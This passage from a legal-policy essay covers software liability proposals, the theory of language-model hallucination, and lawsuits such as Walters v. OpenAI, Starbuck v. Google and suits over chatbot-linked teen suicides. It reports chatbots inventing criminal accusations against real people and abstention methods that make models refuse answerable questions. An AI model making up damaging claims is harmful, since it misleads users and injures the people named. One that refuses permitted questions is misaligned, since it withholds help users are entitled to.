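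Automatic liability for every buffer overflow would therefore hold makers liable for some flaws that reasonable care would not have prevented. In 2025 Dempsey largely avoided this problem by asking whether the developer could have used any reasonably available alternative that would have eliminated the entire class of flaw. A company starting a new product in C would have trouble showing that it had no such alternative, while a company maintaining 20-year-old code might show that it had added the partial protections that were practical. This test is fairer than automatic liability but less predictable because, as Dempsey acknowledged, the answer may depend heavily on context.

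He used the same examples against the innovation claim. He argued that companies that still used half-century-old programming languages were failing to innovate in security, and that liability would give them a reason to start. Like Schneier in 2003, he was willing to give up some new features for safer software. He said research suggests that regulation can promote innovation, but he gave no figures for software.

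### Lawsuits and diverted effort

Lipner thought liability was the wrong approach altogether. He had created Microsoft's secure development process and now ran SAFECode, an industry nonprofit. He argued that a floor narrow enough to apply without endless disputes would leave compliant software "woefully vulnerable."

Lipner saw the opposite problem in the safe harbor. Dempsey had praised Microsoft's 168-page development manual for being specific, but Lipner pointed out that its list of 32 memory errors that developers must fix applied to one tool from 2008. Companies with other tools or languages could not use it, so each vendor would need its own detailed standard, and few outsiders had the skill to judge whether that standard was adequate. The government had already abandoned a 2004 attempt to evaluate vendors' development processes, partly for lack of qualified evaluators.

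Without a trusted evaluator, Lipner expected an "avalanche" of lawsuits in which plaintiffs would cite a vulnerability as proof that the vendor had not earned the safe harbor. Even if courts dismissed most of them, vendors would spend money on lawyers and defensive paperwork instead of security. Henry Young, senior director of policy at the software trade group BSA, made a similar argument in The Record's *The struggle for software liability*, saying that time spent thinking about liability might leave less for "higher-value activities".

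Neither Lipner nor Young estimated how much effort liability would divert. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, replied that the car industry had survived regulation without lawyers suing it out of existence. Her reply addresses the fear that liability would ruin the software industry, but Lipner was worried about how companies would spend their security budgets. Dempsey's rule that an attacker must have exploited the flaw and caused harm would reduce the number of suits, though attacks are common enough that many suits would remain. The cost of a suit would also depend on the type of flaw. A lawyer can prove in minutes that a router has a default password, while a dispute over whether a company tested a large program properly could need months of expert work.

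Lipner preferred to build on Executive Order 14028, which President Biden had signed in May 2021. It required companies selling software to the federal government to attest that they followed secure development practices. A company that lied could lose contracts or face penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Lipner wanted to extend this system to more kinds of software, audit vendors that raised suspicion, and make companies publish detailed descriptions of their processes so that customers could compare them.

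This would cost less than litigation and might prevent harm, but it would not compensate anyone for a loss. Dempsey also thought the attestations were too weak. The form asked suppliers only to encrypt sensitive data in their development systems "to the extent practicable" and to make "a good-faith effort" to keep their sources of code trustworthy. He wanted them to attest to facts about the product, for example that it had no default passwords and no vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting.

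### Ordinary products liability and malpractice

Sharma and her Fordham colleague Benjamin Zipursky thought ordinary products liability law could handle defective software. Their approach, as Pell and Dempsey discussed, applies the design-defect test to software without requiring a plaintiff to reconstruct how the company made its decisions. Dempsey adopted this test for the middle of his scheme but thought it was too slow and uncertain to use alone.

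The car cases give some support to both sides. *Larsen* required safer designs without a federal list of permitted steering shafts, but the Seventh Circuit took nine more years to follow. Ordinary products liability can also apply to a new kind of dangerous design immediately, while CISA would first have to add it to the floor. But vendors would have less warning, and juries might disagree about similar products.

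In *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, Musser (2025) objected that most of the proposals made vendors liable only for vulnerabilities. Musser compared two disasters that each caused about $10 billion in losses. In the NotPetya attack of 2017, hackers backed by Russia inserted malicious code into accounting software made by a small Ukrainian company, Linkos Group. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update, apparently without proper testing, and crashed computers around the world. Most of the proposals could make Linkos liable but not CrowdStrike, because CrowdStrike's failure involved no attacker.

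Dempsey's scheme would not necessarily make Linkos pay, since a plaintiff would still have to prove a defect and the safe harbor might apply. But his requirement that an attacker exploit the flaw would exclude CrowdStrike's mistake, even if the company had been careless. Musser also argued that liability for vulnerabilities alone would encourage vendors to rush out buggy patches for minor security flaws. And whether a bug is a vulnerability can depend on how a customer has set up the program, or on an attack invented years later.

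Musser would instead limit who can sue. Software developers would owe a duty like that of professionals under malpractice law, covering ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. They would owe it only to people in "near-privity", meaning those who have a contract with the developer or a relationship close to a contractual one. Malpractice is already an exception to the economic loss rule. The limit on plaintiffs would also address the fear that one mistake could bankrupt a company with millions of users.

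Letting only a vendor's customers sue would limit liability for enormous losses better than a list of weaknesses would, because a flaw on the list could hurt just as many people as any other. It would probably also spare volunteers who write open-source code, since their users usually aren't customers. But an airline passenger stranded by CrowdStrike's update would get nothing from CrowdStrike. The customers who could sue would also have accepted the vendor's licence, so the law would still have to limit the disclaimers in it.

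### What became of the proposal

The White House consulted on software liability throughout 2024. According to The Record, the Office of the National Cyber Director invited legal experts to a symposium in April, and BSA hosted officials and its member companies a few weeks later. Most of the legal experts' advice favoured lawsuits under tort law, but Nick Leiserson, an assistant director at the office, said it was considering "a more regulatory approach" to the standard of care. The office expected to finish consulting by the end of March 2025, but it had not proposed a bill when President Trump was inaugurated that January.

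In his last days in office, Biden ordered software suppliers to submit evidence for their attestations. Trump removed that requirement in June 2025. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the government-wide rule on collecting attestations and left each agency to decide what to ask of its suppliers. Less than two years after Lipner recommended this system as the practical alternative to liability, it had lost much of its force.

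In his March 2026 cybersecurity strategy, Trump promised to "address liability" but did not explain how. The phrase could mean new duties for vendors or new protection from lawsuits, and the administration's record on supplier requirements makes protection more likely. vtrandy pointed out in *Cybersecurity’s Original Sin* that Congress had passed no software liability law in the three years since Biden's strategy. The European Union, meanwhile, had extended its product liability rules to software.

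### AI tools and hard-to-detect flaws

A safe harbor for hard-to-detect flaws covers less as detection improves, and AI is improving it quickly. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair bugs. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the average cost per task was about $152. Under Learned Hand's formula, this lower burden of searching makes it easier to call a vendor negligent for skipping the search. By late 2026, a list of approved practices that included fuzz testing but no AI search would look dated. Courts would still need to judge a vendor by the tools available when it released the program, because a flaw that an AI agent finds in an hour today may have been practically impossible to find in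 2020. That standard fits less well once the vendor can scan its old products again, since attackers can scan them too. Schneier has imagined AI agents that continuously scan and patch a customer's software, but licences would have to allow this, and somebody would have to be responsible when a patch broke the program.

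## The argument applied to AI errors, 2023 to 2026

AI developers can make a version of the argument that all software has bugs, because nobody knows how to build a general-purpose language model that never makes mistakes. The best-known mistake is the hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact.

A programmer who finds a buffer overflow can usually fix the faulty line and send out a patch, but a language model's false statement usually can't be traced to a single line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and many of those numbers together produce each sentence. Developers can train the model further, connect it to a search engine or filter its output, but each remedy may change its behaviour elsewhere. In December 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian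 mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim about him, and the filter blocked every true statement that used his name as well as the false claim.

A developer's mistake is harder to find when no line of code is faulty, but negligence law doesn't require a faulty line. A plaintiff has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and whether one exists depends partly on why models hallucinate.

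### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) provides the best technical support for the impossibility claim. It proves that certain models must hallucinate at some minimum rate even if their training data contain no errors. The proof covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. It assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30 percent of them.

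*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Suppose the training data contain a billion statements of people's birthdays, and 200 million of them (20 percent) are the only mention of that person's birthday. Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how often the next item will be new. By that estimate, about 20 percent of the birthdays in fresh text from the same sources would be ones the model has never seen. A calibrated model states unseen birthdays about as often as fresh text does, but it has to guess the date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

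With at least 99 percent probability, the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For s = 0.2, N = 1 billion and δ = 0, the minimum is about 18.9 percent.

This minimum applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers train a base model further before release and can teach it to abstain when unsure, though this makes it somewhat less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala had already warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They found no statistical reason for a model to misstate facts that appear repeatedly in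 its training data. They also found none for errors in summarising a document that the user supplies, since a program can check the summary against the document.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucinations largely to how developers score their models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave credit for a right answer and none for answering "I don't know," so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right. A developer that trains its model to excel on the usual tests is therefore making a design choice that increases hallucinations, and the impossibility claim does not excuse it.

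But a system that abstains too often is less useful. A system that refuses every question never hallucinates, so *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) argues that the important question is how many questions a hallucination-free system can still answer correctly. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested a method for making three older OpenAI models abstain. The method cut hallucinations to between 0 and 4 percent, but two of the models also refused 10 percent of the questions they had enough information to answer. The benefit can also vary greatly between models. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports an adjustment that reduced how often ten small models wrongly committed to an answer. The rate fell from 38 to 15 percent in one Qwen model, but only from 43 to 41 percent in one Gemma model.

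The proofs also define hallucination differently from how a court would define a harmful falsehood. In Kalai and Vempala's original framework, according to *Innovation* (2026), a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. A true statement could meet that definition, but nobody could win a defamation case over it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI in June 2023 over a hallucination. The facts come mainly from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). Walters's friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT about the Second Amendment Foundation's lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. In a new conversation, he gave it only a link. ChatGPT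 replied that it could not open documents on the internet, but Riehl entered the link again, and it described an embezzlement case that did not exist. When he repeated the request, it named Walters as the defendant.

Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had the real complaint, so he knew the summary was wrong. He confirmed within about 90 minutes that ChatGPT had invented the accusation, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters typed in the same requests and could not reproduce the error.

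Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not make this error inevitable. ChatGPT had summarised the text correctly when given it, and had correctly declined when given only a link. A system that kept declining would have avoided the error.

In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out her three grounds:

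- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of actual facts about Walters.
- **Fault.** Walters had not shown negligence. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and he had not done that either.
- **Damages.** Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can seek punitive damages.

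The second ground bears most directly on the impossibility claim. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements". Cason rejected this argument as amounting to strict liability. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her reasoning that a developer would then be liable for any mistaken output, "no matter the care it took".

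OpenAI had evidence of care from its expert, Christopher Jules White, who described how the company trained its models with human feedback to reduce hallucinations. He considered it "nearly impossible" to predict and prevent every way a model might err. Walters offered no expert to contradict him. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) asserted that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although a section of OpenAI's memorandum did deny it. He relied on OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT made things up, and he quoted the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as trusting ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

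Cason applied an ordinary negligence standard to the evidence in front of her and gave AI developers no immunity for errors. A plaintiff who could show, for example, that competitors blocked summaries of unopened links would have had a better case. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and Walters would have lost anyway because he had no damages.

Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, had urged Cason to look for specific unreasonable conduct. They suggested applying products liability principles to a developer's design decisions before release, and the law on how people oversee their agents to its supervision afterwards. Cason found no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and these standards would give a future plaintiff a starting point for providing it.

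OpenAI's warnings helped it on both meaning and fault. A notice under the text box told users that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". In the older software cases, a disclaimer limited the rights of a customer who had accepted it. Here the warnings to Riehl weakened the claim of Walters, who had not agreed to them. Goldman noted that if such warnings are enough to prevent defamation, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. He also worried that OpenAI's dominance in effect lets it set the industry standard by which courts judge it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that warnings will keep their force as people come to trust AI and stop checking its output.

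### Cases with notice, losses or injuries

Later plaintiffs have had stronger facts. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, complained publicly to Google in December 2023 that its chatbot had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He sent Google's lawyers two letters in the summer of 2025. He alleges that over the next two months Google's AI falsely told users that he had committed sexual assault, taken part in the 2021 Capitol riot and abused an ex-wife who does not exist.

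In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She did not decide whether Google was at fault, because she had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true and Delaware's standard at this stage is low. Some of the evidence is also strange because it comes from the AI itself. Starbuck says the output of Google's AI included an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 people, and Google replied that his own lawsuit portrays the AI as unreliable. But his complaints to Google could matter a great deal at trial, because he says he told the company about false statements concerning him, whereas OpenAI knew only that ChatGPT made errors in general.

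Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, claims to have suffered financial losses, which Walters had not. Google's AI search summary contained the false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and customers cancelled contracts, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The company is seeking more than $100 million. A federal court returned the case to state court in January 2026.

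A court in Munich took a different view of warnings. UTS (2026) reported that Google's search summaries had wrongly linked two local publishers to scams. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check its sources. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, the court rejected this argument, partly because the cited sources did not support the claims. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements and ordered the company to stop repeating the falsehoods. Google said it would appeal. German law allows such an order without proof of fault, so the ruling does not make Google pay damages for every hallucination. Google has to suppress particular false claims it now knows about, which is much easier than preventing all false claims.

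Other lawsuits treat chatbots as defective products. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her products liability claims to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas in its conversations. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records that the court refused to let the company appeal early. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

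The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI in California. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they claim strict liability and negligence, both for defective design and for failure to warn. The inevitability of errors is a weak defense against complaints like these, because a company can check ages or end a dangerous conversation even if its model sometimes makes mistakes.

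### What should an injured person have to prove?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, sees software's freedom from tort law as one source of the industry's innovation and does not want to lose that advantage in AI. The industry's record is consistent with his view, but it is weak evidence that freedom from tort law helped cause the innovation. Software companies also had cheap distribution, plentiful investment and few licensing rules, and the United States has no similar software industry that grew up under ordinary tort law to compare them with.

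The law professors Catherine Sharkey and Maarten Herbosch think courts can use existing products liability law. A plaintiff would then focus on the product, for instance by showing that the harm would have been prevented if the system declined to answer more often, without losing an unreasonable number of answers. Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, would have courts examine what the system's developers did. His approach suits AI when nobody can say exactly how a model should behave, because a court can still ask whether the developer tested it and responded to warning signs. But the developer holds the records, and an injured user may be unable to afford experts to interpret them.

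Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a partial solution to this problem. He defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main law for the development and release of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. He would let some cases reach a jury on the model's behaviour alone. Courts already do this for other accidents under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*. In the classic English case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. The passer-by did not have to show what the workers had done wrong, because barrels rarely fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

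The impossibility claim has some force here. Careful developers' models also hallucinate, so one wrong birthday is weak evidence that a model's developer was careless. An error is stronger evidence of carelessness if competent developers have nearly eliminated errors of that kind.

Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage companies from investigating risks. A test that reveals a danger may later become a plaintiff's strongest evidence, so a company might prefer not to run it. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating a failure to test as negligence in itself, but they would have to decide which tests a careful company would have run.

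### Fitting Dempsey's scheme to AI

Dempsey's scheme for ordinary software has a floor of banned flaws, a design-defect test above it and a safe harbor for hard-to-detect flaws. The floor is the hardest part to adapt to AI. A default password is either present or absent, but a model might invent an accusation once in 10,000 conversations. A floor for AI would often have to set a maximum failure rate on a specified test, and developers could train their models to pass that test without making them more reliable elsewhere. Regulators could still set some definite rules, such as requiring a company to act on a specific complaint by a deadline or forbidding a product from claiming to have read a document it could not open.

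The design-defect test is easier to apply to AI errors, because experts can run two versions of a model on the same questions and count the false answers and unnecessary refusals. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would put AI systems under a federal products liability law. People could sue over unreasonable designs and inadequate warnings, and developers could not use contracts to escape liability. Under the bill, the claim that errors are impossible to avoid would not rule out liability, but courts would still have to decide which designs are reasonable.

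Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would create a safe harbor protecting developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients. Developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail, and would lose protection for reckless conduct. These conditions are mainly about disclosure. A company could describe a serious weakness accurately, leave it in place and keep its protection, whereas Dempsey's safe harbor requires sound development practices. Under Ball's proposal, private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers, and certification would shield them from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. The scheme's value would depend on how strict the certifiers were, and they would be competing for the developers' business. Both Senate bills will lapse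 if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but need not prove negligence. Courts can presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or the manufacturer withheld evidence. Manufacturers cannot disclaim liability by contract. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

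The directive would not have helped Walters, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to personal property or data, but not damage to reputation. It also may not cover every harmful hallucination, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product after a reader followed its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The case would be harder to decide if a chatbot had given the same advice, because the software that generated the advice is a product.

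The directive has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Member states can restrict it. The defence is a limited version of the impossibility claim, since proving that some defects are inevitable is not enough; the particular defect must have been impossible to discover. AI developers would find it hard to use for hallucinations in general, because they warn users about them. The defence also avoids part of the problem that Ramakrishnan describes, because the test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company gains nothing by choosing not to look.
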